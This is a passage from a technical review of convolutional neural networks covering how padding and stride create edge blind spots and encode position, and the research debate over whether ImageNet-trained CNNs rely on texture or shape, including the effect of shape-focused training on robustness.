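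Symmetric padding fills the border with a mirror image of the values next to it, so a uniform map stays uniform. With this change, the detector could find lights in the former blind band. Alsallakh and colleagues also retrained the detector with symmetric padding and measured its average precision, a summary score that counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. Average precision rose from 49.58% to 57% when the required overlap was 50%, and from 3.7% to 8.44% when it was 75%. Lights near the right and bottom edges remained hard to detect because the input size still made the padding uneven.

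### Why 225 pixels can work better than 224

A layer with a stride of 2 may use the padding on one side of the image and miss it on the other. It uses both sides only if

input size = stride × (output size − 1) + filter size − 2 × padding

For a filter 3 pixels wide with a stride of 2, padding of 1 adds a zero at each end of a row, so 224 pixels become 226 places. The filter starts on the left-hand zero, and its 112th and last position covers places 223 to 225, so it never reaches the zero at place 226. The formula gives 2 × 111 + 3 − 2 = 223, not the required 224. A row of 225 pixels has room for 113 positions, and the last one ends on the right-hand zero. The formula then gives 2 × 112 + 3 − 2 = 225, as required.

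ResNets halve their maps five times, and the same condition applies each time. An input of 224 shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, and fails the condition at every step because the size going in is always even. An input of 225 shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and meets the condition at every step. But the right size depends on the network's design, and 224 suits VGG-16 because it halves its maps with 2×2 pooling and no padding.

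When a ResNet processes 224-pixel images, the filters in its stride-2 layers cover padding at the top and left but never at the bottom or right. After training, some of the filters near these layers had lopsided average weights. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five networks on images enlarged to 225 pixels by adding a row and a column of constant values, each on a randomly chosen side. The additions contained no information about the scene, but the filters became much more symmetrical and all five networks became more accurate on ImageNet.

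| Network | Top-1 accuracy, 224×224 | Top-1 accuracy, 225×225 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

The published version, *Mind the Pad* (2021), adds a control at 226 pixels. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 did no better at that size than at 225, which suggests the gain does not come simply from larger images. But a 226-pixel image also shrinks to 113 pixels at the first step, so its padding is uneven in only one layer out of five. Images of both sizes end in an 8×8 map, while 224 ends in a 7×7 map, so the larger final map could explain some of the gain. Enlarging the same pictures to 256 pixels would be a cleaner test, because that size gives an 8×8 map with uneven padding at every step.

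### Poor detection near the border can have another cause

Many detectors do worse near the edges of a picture, but padding may not be the main reason. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, divided images into five rings and measured average precision in each. All ten detectors they tested did worst in the outermost ring. GFocal, for example, scored 31.1 there and 43.8 in the centre on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

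To test whether position itself was to blame, Zheng and colleagues cut 14,976 objects out of another collection and placed them in a 3×3 grid on a black canvas. GFocal did no better in the central cell than in the others. But in every cell, objects from the middle of their original photographs were easier to detect than objects from near the edge. They conclude that objects from the middle and objects from near the edge look different in ways people don't notice, and that detectors are trained on fewer of those from near the edge.

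This does not contradict the traffic-light result, because a nine-cell grid is too coarse to reveal a narrow blind band. The two causes can also combine. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) argues that zero padding changes the activations of objects near the edge, and that networks handle these objects badly because training pictures mostly show objects in the centre. Moving objects towards the edge during training improved accuracy there, as did wrap-around padding.

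### Padding tells a network where things are

A convolutional network can learn to use an object's position even when it ends in global pooling, which in principle should make its output independent of position. In Kayhan and van Gemert's *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a network with a single 5×5 filter and zero padding learned to distinguish perfectly between images with a patch in the top left corner and images with the same patch in the bottom right.

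A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. The filter 1, 0, 0 copies each value one place to the right. It turns the row 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, whose maximum is 1. But it turns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 into all zeros, because the 1 has moved off the end of the map. The maximum therefore depends on which end the object was at. Deeper networks can detect position even far from the border. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two corners apart after the researchers added a black margin of 128 pixels on every side.

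A network can then use position as a shortcut. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a small network to report whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. They then tested the network on images with the same arrangement and on images with the heights swapped.

| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
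|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Leaving out the padding made the problem worse, because the filters then cover edge pixels from even fewer positions. Full convolution widens the border of zeros until every number in the filter passes over every pixel, so the filter can't miss anything at the edge. This helped most when training data were scarce. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 ImageNet images per class, but made little difference with the whole dataset. Full convolution also enlarges every feature map, and training ResNet-50 took 15% longer.

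Networks also learn to encode position without any such incentive. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained one extra layer to turn the networks' feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the input. The layer's output had a correlation with the correct picture of 0.933 for ResNet-152 and 0.742 for VGG-16, compared with 0.012 when the layer worked directly from the pixels. ResNet-152 reached 0.987 even on black images, which contain no clues to position. Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation to 0.381.

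### Do networks need this information?

Some tasks depend on position. In street scenes, for example, the sky is usually above the road. Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG-16 from scratch on segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel of a photograph with its class. The average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 23.1% with zero padding and 12.3% without.

However, removing the padding also shrinks the feature maps, which is itself harmful. In a follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a VGG-11 network tested on small pictures pasted onto a black canvas scored 64.1% with zero padding and 9.2% without. Enlarging the unpadded maps to their usual size brought the score back up to 61.9%. On a white canvas, the network scored 49.2% with the enlarged maps, compared with 58.6% with zero padding.

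Reflect padding, which mirrors the pixels near the edge but leaves out the outermost one, is a fairer comparison for zero padding. It keeps the maps at full size but carries less information about position. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, a standard segmentation network scored 74.0% with zeros and 73.9% with reflection. In the outermost 5% of the picture, it scored 72.6% with zeros and 71.9% with reflection. Reflection did better in recognising textures, where position is irrelevant. On one dataset of ground surfaces, ResNet-50 scored 85.0% with reflection and 81.7% with zeros. In these tests, knowing the position therefore had a small benefit that depended on the task.

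Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for individual filters that detect the border. They compared each filter's activations along the four borders with its most extreme activations elsewhere, to exclude ordinary edge detectors. About 2% of filters qualified: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet.

They then switched only those 81 filters in ResNet-50 to reflect padding, without retraining. The total probability the network assigned to "cheetah" across the ImageNet validation images rose by 10%, and the total for "drum" fell by 9%. Switching 81 randomly chosen filters had little effect on most classes. But among the 5,000 images whose class scores changed most, the top answer changed for only 67. Padding-aware filters thus affect the network's confidence in many classes but rarely determine its top answer.

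### Giving the network coordinates

If a task needs position, the designer can supply it directly. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoordConv, which adds two channels to a layer's input. One holds the row number of each position and the other the column number, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. The layer then applies its filters as usual. If training sets the weights on these channels to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

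A surprisingly hard toy task motivated CoordConv. A network receives a pair of coordinates and must light up the matching pixel on a 64×64 grid. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a random 80% of 3,136 positions and tested them on the rest. The best ordinary network had about 200,000 weights and reached 86% accuracy after more than an hour of training. CoordConv had about 7,500 weights and reached 100% in 10 to 20 seconds. When the networks were tested on a quarter of the grid that they had not seen in training, ordinary networks failed almost completely, while CoordConv still scored 100%.

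The gains on other tasks were uneven. CoordConv improved the overlap between predicted and true boxes by 24% when finding handwritten digits on a canvas. It improved play in six of nine Atari games and slightly worsened it in one. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's top-five accuracy by 0.04 points, a statistically insignificant gain. CoordConv does not change the padding, so it would not remove a blind band. A network could also use the coordinates as a shortcut, just as it used the heights of the coloured blocks.

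### Whether practice has changed

Zero padding is still the usual choice. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues wrote in 2023 that alternatives had seen "very limited adoption", because networks score better with fixed padding when the training and test images come from the same source. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) still describes zeros as the most common choice. Zero padding is also used for its speed. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, it can make training and inference up to 50% faster than the alternatives. The 225-pixel input avoids most of the slowdown that the alternatives cause, but it is unclear how many people have adopted it.

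Networks can also learn to compensate for the zeros. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) fills the border with values predicted from nearby pixels, in networks that sharpen low-resolution images. This improved the results only slightly, mostly near the edges, because the networks had learned to compensate for every type of padding.

Physical simulation is an exception, since errors at the edge matter there and researchers often know how the edge should behave. The 2026 phase-field study matches its padding to the physics at each boundary, which still means zeros at the top edge. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) found that padding with either zeros or copies of the nearest value reduced accuracy at the edges. It instead trains separate filters for the interior, the four edges and the four corners, which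 multiplies the number of trainable weights by nine.

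## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

Texture bias, if networks have it, is a flaw in what they learn, unlike the problems caused by strides and padding. A network with this bias recognises an object by its surface rather than its outline. Researchers long assumed that networks rely on shape, and the pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published seemed to show layers assembling edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this view the shape hypothesis and argue against it with an experiment that became the standard test of texture bias. In 2025 and 2026, two other groups ran different tests on the same architecture, ResNet-50, and found little or no such bias.

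### How much a network can do with small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use the overall shape of an object. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. In the three resulting networks, called BagNets, each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A BagNet computes a score for every class in every patch and then averages over all P patches:

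score for class c = (1/P) × Σ (score for c in patch p)

A BagNet therefore cannot tell whether a wheel is under a car or above it.

The BagNet with 33-pixel patches included the correct class in its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet's validation images. The 17-pixel version reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues list 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together.

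Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most because the network adds up the patch scores. It recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera. It recognised flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by their lettering, and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. A beak or a finger is a small shape and not a surface pattern, so BagNets are evidence about small features in general, not just texture.

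The BagNet results don't prove that ordinary networks work the same way. To test this, Brendel and Bethge covered squares in photographs, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering several well-separated squares together must equal the sum of their separate effects. VGG-16 came close to this when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks deviated more.

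They then covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to the 33-pixel BagNet, about an eighth of the picture. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. It fell less, to 0.37, 0.53 and 0.60, when they covered the squares that each network's own gradient map ranked highest. So the features that BagNets use also matter to ordinary networks, though less to the deeper ones.

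### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks classify objects by shape or texture when the two conflict. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that four well-known networks all classified correctly.

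They combined the two sets by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of an image until a network's activations resemble those for the object picture at each position, while a set of statistics resembles those for the texture picture. The statistics form a table called a Gram matrix. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, give the formula for the entry that links feature maps i and j:

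G(i,j) = Σₘ F(i,m) × F(j,m)

F(i,m) is the value of map i at position m. Suppose one map contains 1, 0, 1, 0 and another contains 1, 0, 0, 1. Their products at each position are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the Gram matrix entry for the two maps, which is the sum of these products, is 1. Rearranging the positions of both maps in the same way doesn't change this sum. A Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

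There were 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of shape and texture categories. When scoring, the researchers excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the same images. The score ignores every answer that matches neither category:

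shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs restyled as random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time, so the bias towards texture is not built into the architecture.

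Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on images made without style transfer, by filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because the images separate shape from texture less clearly.

### Problems with the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise several objections to this experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so an aeroplane in the style of clocks may be covered in bits of clock face. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture category covers more area than the shape category. The icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased unsure participants towards shape.

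An experiment supports the point about the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background but left on the object. Shape bias rose substantially, although the networks and shapes were unchanged. The increase was about as large as that from training on restyled photographs.

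The human result is also less clear than it looks. People may choose the shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people recognised almost all the texture pictures before style transfer, so the transfer seems to have obscured them. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, participants told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore, but difficulty recognising the texture would also explain it.

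Style transfer also relies on a convolutional network to define texture, originally one from the VGG family. This may be one reason why VGG-16 had the strongest texture bias of the four networks. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a related method, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The same reliance on VGG weakens this result, because the method preserves only the Gram matrices of VGG features, and it does not work with ResNets.

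Kim and colleagues object to the score as well. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. A network that recognises 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. The ratio can also rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

Training can raise a real network's shape bias while lowering its score on a test of shape alone. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny image alterations designed to change its answer. One ResNet-50 given a strong form of this training had a shape bias of 0.74 on cue-conflict images, compared with 0.22 after ordinary training. But its score on a separate test of shape alone fell from 0.56 to 0.43.

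Testing another of their objections supported the original diagnosis. The standard scoring considers only 16 categories, so a network whose top answer is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "cat" is its best answer among the 16. When Kim and colleagues recalculated the score with all the labels available, ResNet-50's texture share rose from 0.78 to just over 0.80.

### Removing one cue at a time

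A cue may win a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network could manage without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and made four changes:

- To break up the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares.
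- To break up local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, but chose from a grid of words, which avoided the problem with icons. Each result below is the accuracy divided by the accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 97% for people and between 93% and 95% for the networks listed.

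| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. The scoring slightly exaggerates the drop from shuffling, because an answer counted only if its probability was above 0.5. When they counted the top answer whatever its probability, the figures were 84% and 36%.

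The pattern also holds beyond the 16 broad categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% with reduced texture and 24% with shuffled squares, and it depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. Texture probably matters more here than with the 16 categories because many of the classes are closely related. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of many dog breeds, was among the classes for which the network relied most on texture. The network depended unusually little on local shape for corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, as one might expect of things covered by a repeating pattern.

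Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the 6×6 grid without changing its architecture. This training runs for longer and alters the images more heavily, for example by pasting a piece of one picture into another. ViT did about as well as this ResNet-50, so transformers as a class don't seem to be better at using shape. CLIP, a transformer that learned to match images with captions, was the closest to people. But modern training is not always enough, since EfficientNet, another convolutional design, kept only 24% on the 6×6 grid.

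Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. The medical networks depended most on colour, which carries diagnostic information in pictures of skin and stained tissue. Results varied between datasets, and colour made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite networks were more sensitive to reduced texture than the medical networks or those trained on everyday photographs.

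Relying on texture is not a flaw in the satellite case, because a field or a residential district is largely a pattern when seen from above. Elephant skin is also a valid reason to answer "elephant", unlike a copyright tag, which is a shortcut. Relying on texture causes problems when the same kind of object appears with a different surface.

### How much each change removes

The comparison between 80% and 28% is unfair because the filter removed less texture than the shuffling removed shape. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived in 800 ImageNet pictures, using nearly the same settings. They measured texture by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well edges matched the original's. The filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling on a 6×6 grid left 18% of the shape. Coarse patterns with strong contrast, such as wide stripes, are especially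 likely to survive a filter that preserves edges.

Shuffling also creates false edges wherever squares that don't belong together meet. The measurements could not reveal this, because Burgert and colleagues capped the texture score at 100%, which hid any added detail. But they did control for false edges by copying the seams, two pixels wide, from a shuffled picture and laying them over the unshuffled original.

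| Network | Grid | Accuracy with seams only | Accuracy with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4×4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8×8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4×4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8×8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8×8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling does more damage than seams alone, as Burgert and colleagues stress, but the seams still account for 40% to 50% of the loss for the ResNet-50 with basic training. Some of that reflects a real loss of shape, because the seams also interrupt the contours they cross.

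The control also helps test whether networks with modern training might do better on shuffled images just because they are used to seams, since their training includes pictures with pasted rectangles. On the 8×8 grid, seams alone hurt the modern ResNet-50 as much as the basic one, but shuffling hurt it far less. Familiarity with seams can't explain that difference, although the training may have taught the network to recognise objects from fragments.

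A rough calculation with these corrections suggests that the case for local shape over texture is weaker than the headline figures imply. When filtering removed 48% of the texture, ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy. When shuffling removed 82% of the shape, it lost 72%. If losses grew in proportion to the amount removed, shape would matter about twice as much as texture, rather than the three and a half times implied by the raw losses. If false edges also caused nearly half the loss from shuffling, the two cues would matter about equally, though neither assumption is secure.

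### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues think Burgert's test does not fully account for fine texture and still relies on ratios. The objection to ratios hardly applies to the networks in the first table, which all started from nearly the same accuracy. Kim and colleagues also report that three ResNet-50s trained on images meant to encourage the use of shape showed no greater preference for shape on Burgert's test.

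Their own test, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture separately. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as cheetah and strawberry, with 300 source pictures for each. To isolate shape, software cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws its contours in white on black. To isolate texture, it takes patches from inside the object, where there is no outline, and rearranges them without leaving a visible grid. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

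The measure uses the rank of the correct class among all the labels, not just whether it came first. If r is the rank for each of N images, then

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r

For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. A network has one sensitivity for shape and another for texture, and its texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. (The sensitivities they list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) One of the modern training recipes raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity to 0.83 and its texture sensitivity to 0.67, an improvement in the use of both cues that the ratio alone would not show. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher sensitivities tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

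The near-even split is compatible with the cue-conflict result because the tests measure different things. REFINED-BIAS does not set the cues against each other. A network may recognise an hourglass from its contours and a cheetah from its fur equally well, yet still classify an hourglass shape covered in cheetah fur as a cheetah. De Paolis and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that shape and texture information coexist inside the network, and that the bias arises mainly when the final layer uses them to classify the image. In 2020, Katherine Hermann and colleagues had traced the bias mainly to training rather than architecture.

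The choice of classes also affects the balance between texture and shape. Kim and colleagues picked classes with one distinctive cue, and designed the test so that both cues would be easy to recognise. When they used less distinctive classes, the expected effects of shape-focused training disappeared. A preference of 0.49 therefore describes how ResNet-50 handles good examples of each cue, not how it weighs them in a typical photograph. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it showed that shape-focused training increases the preference for shape, which assumes such training works as intended.

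### The same pieces in two arrangements

None of these tests directly measures whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues designed one that does, using pairs of pictures called visual anagrams. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. At each step, the generator estimates how to make the picture look more like a wolf and the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then combines the two corrections.

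Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network can tell them apart only by how the pieces are arranged. There are 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal, and a pair counts only if the network classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing would succeed in 1 of 81 pairs, or 1.2%. Unlike a ratio, this score cannot rise just because a network has become worse at using texture.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7% on the anagram test (12 of 72 pairs). A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). Training on restyled photographs greatly increased the shape bias of other networks but hardly changed their anagram scores.

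The pictures look like black paintings on grey, which may put networks that learned only from photographs at a disadvantage. A network that recognised 41% of the individual pictures would also score about 17% if its success on one picture in a pair were independent of its success on the other. But Doshi and colleagues found the same weakness without relying on the networks' answers. They compared the activations for two pictures made of the same pieces with those for two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures with shared pieces produced more similar activations in every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer that also learned from images and text, shared pieces no longer mattered by the final layers, where pictures of the same animal produced the most similar activations.

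### What counts as texture

Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues define it as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes, so a wall of bottles counts. Burgert and colleagues use it for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the outline of an object's part as local shape. Kim and colleagues require a pattern to repeat within patches of various sizes. If a network classifies an aeroplane as a clock because bits of clock face cover it, it is relying on texture by Geirhos's definition but largely on local shape by Burgert's.

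None of these definitions matches ordinary human judgement exactly. De Paolis and colleagues took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or woven, and regrouped them by their Gram matrices. A grouping that agreed perfectly with the human categories would carry about 5.5 bits of information about them. The best grouping from 12 networks carried about 2.7 bits, so Gram matrices, the statistics used in style transfer, capture only about half of what distinguishes these textures for people.

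Definitions also help to resolve an apparent contradiction between two results. A BagNet does well on ImageNet with patches 33 pixels wide, yet shuffling squares 37 pixels wide makes ResNet-50 lose nearly three quarters of its accuracy. If ResNet-50 worked like a BagNet, one might expect it to cope with this shuffling.

But a BagNet's patches overlap, and most of them would cross a seam. A 33-pixel patch has 192 possible positions along each side of a 224-pixel image. It fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 positions, or 30 across a row of six squares. The share of patches that stay intact is therefore (30/192)², or about 2%, compared with about 43% on the 3×3 grid. A BagNet should do reasonably well on the coarse grid and badly on the fine one, as ResNet-50 did with 83% and 28%. Brendel and Bethge themselves warned that overlapping receptive fields make it hard to scramble an image without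 changing its local features.

Fine texture should survive much better, because about 65% of patches 9 pixels wide would remain intact on the 6×6 grid. The collapse of ResNet-50 therefore suggests that it doesn't depend mainly on fine surface patterns, but it could still depend on features about 30 pixels wide, such as eyes, beaks and keys.

ResNet-50 uses image information that a BagNet cannot. The table combines top-five accuracies listed by Geirhos and colleagues, sensitivities from Kim and colleagues, and anagram scores from Doshi and colleagues.

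| Network | ImageNet, top five | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Anagram pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 0.24 | 0.80 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 16.7% |

ResNet-50 is more than twice as sensitive to shape as the largest BagNet and solves three times as many anagrams, so it seems to use some information about how parts fit together. But it still fails on five out of six anagram pairs, and seems to use much less of this information than the best transformers do.

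Burgert and colleagues did not test a BagNet. Running the 33-pixel version on their shuffled pictures would be a simple check of this account. If its accuracy also collapsed on the 6×6 grid, the collapse of ResNet-50 would not be evidence that ResNet-50 uses any shape larger than a small patch.

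## Does training a network to use shape make it more reliable?

After diagnosing a texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 to use shape, and the new network handled many kinds of image distortion better. They attributed the improvement to the fact that noise, rain and snow disturb surface texture more than outlines. Many researchers then came to believe that a preference for shape could make networks more reliable. Others tested whether using shape had actually caused the improvement.

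### Repainting the training images

Geirhos and colleagues built a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline and label, but brushwork replaces the texture of its fur. A bus may get the same brushwork, so texture no longer predicts the label. They did not change the network's architecture or loss function.

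BagNets, which can use only small patches, show how much local information the repainting removes. With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet's top-five accuracy was 70.0% on photographs but 10.0% when it was trained and tested on repainted images. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. But a BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9% on repainted images, so medium-sized pieces of them remain informative.

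ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when it was trained only on repainted images. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) point out in *The Shape of Events* that the cue-conflict test favours a network trained this way, because the test images are also made by style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues used a different transfer method for the training images, which reduces the overlap but does not remove it. Training on restyled photographs hardly helped on visual anagrams.

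The next table shows how the training affected reliability. Object detection is scored by average precision. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A lower corruption error is better, and AlexNet scores 100.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, COCO | Corruption error |
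|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| Repainted images only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 |

Training on repainted images alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 16 points and did not improve detection. Training on repainted images and photographs together, followed by a final round on photographs, gave the best accuracy and detection, but the final round undid more than half of the improvement in corruption error.

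The networks in the last two rows trained for longer than the one in the first, which could explain some of their gains. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, that doubling the length of ordinary training left ResNet-50's accuracy at 76.4%, so longer training alone probably does not explain the higher accuracy. They did not run the same check for detection.

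The network trained only on repainted images had a slightly worse corruption error than the ordinary one, partly because it was less accurate on clean images. In separate tests with noise, low contrast and other distortions, it beat the ordinary network on almost everything except blur. It also did worse on blur in ImageNet-C, where its error was 88.8 for out-of-focus images and 90.9 for zoom blur, compared with 74.7 and 79.9 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network relies on sharp edges, which blur removes.

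### Separating shape from style

Repainting makes texture useless, but it also exposes the network to far more varied images. Either effect could explain why the network does better on damaged images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two by training networks on images with different combinations of photograph, outline and style (*Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, 2021).

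The experiment used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. To isolate shape, an edge detector reduced each photograph to a black-and-white drawing of its edges. These drawings were also repainted in the styles of paintings, and the repainted drawings were blended half and half with the original photographs. Each network trained first on one of these sets of images, then on the same set together with ordinary photographs. All of the networks ended with about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so none had an advantage before their reliability was compared.

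The shape and texture columns count answers to 100 cue-conflict images. The last column averages accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five strengths.

| Training images, besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
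| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

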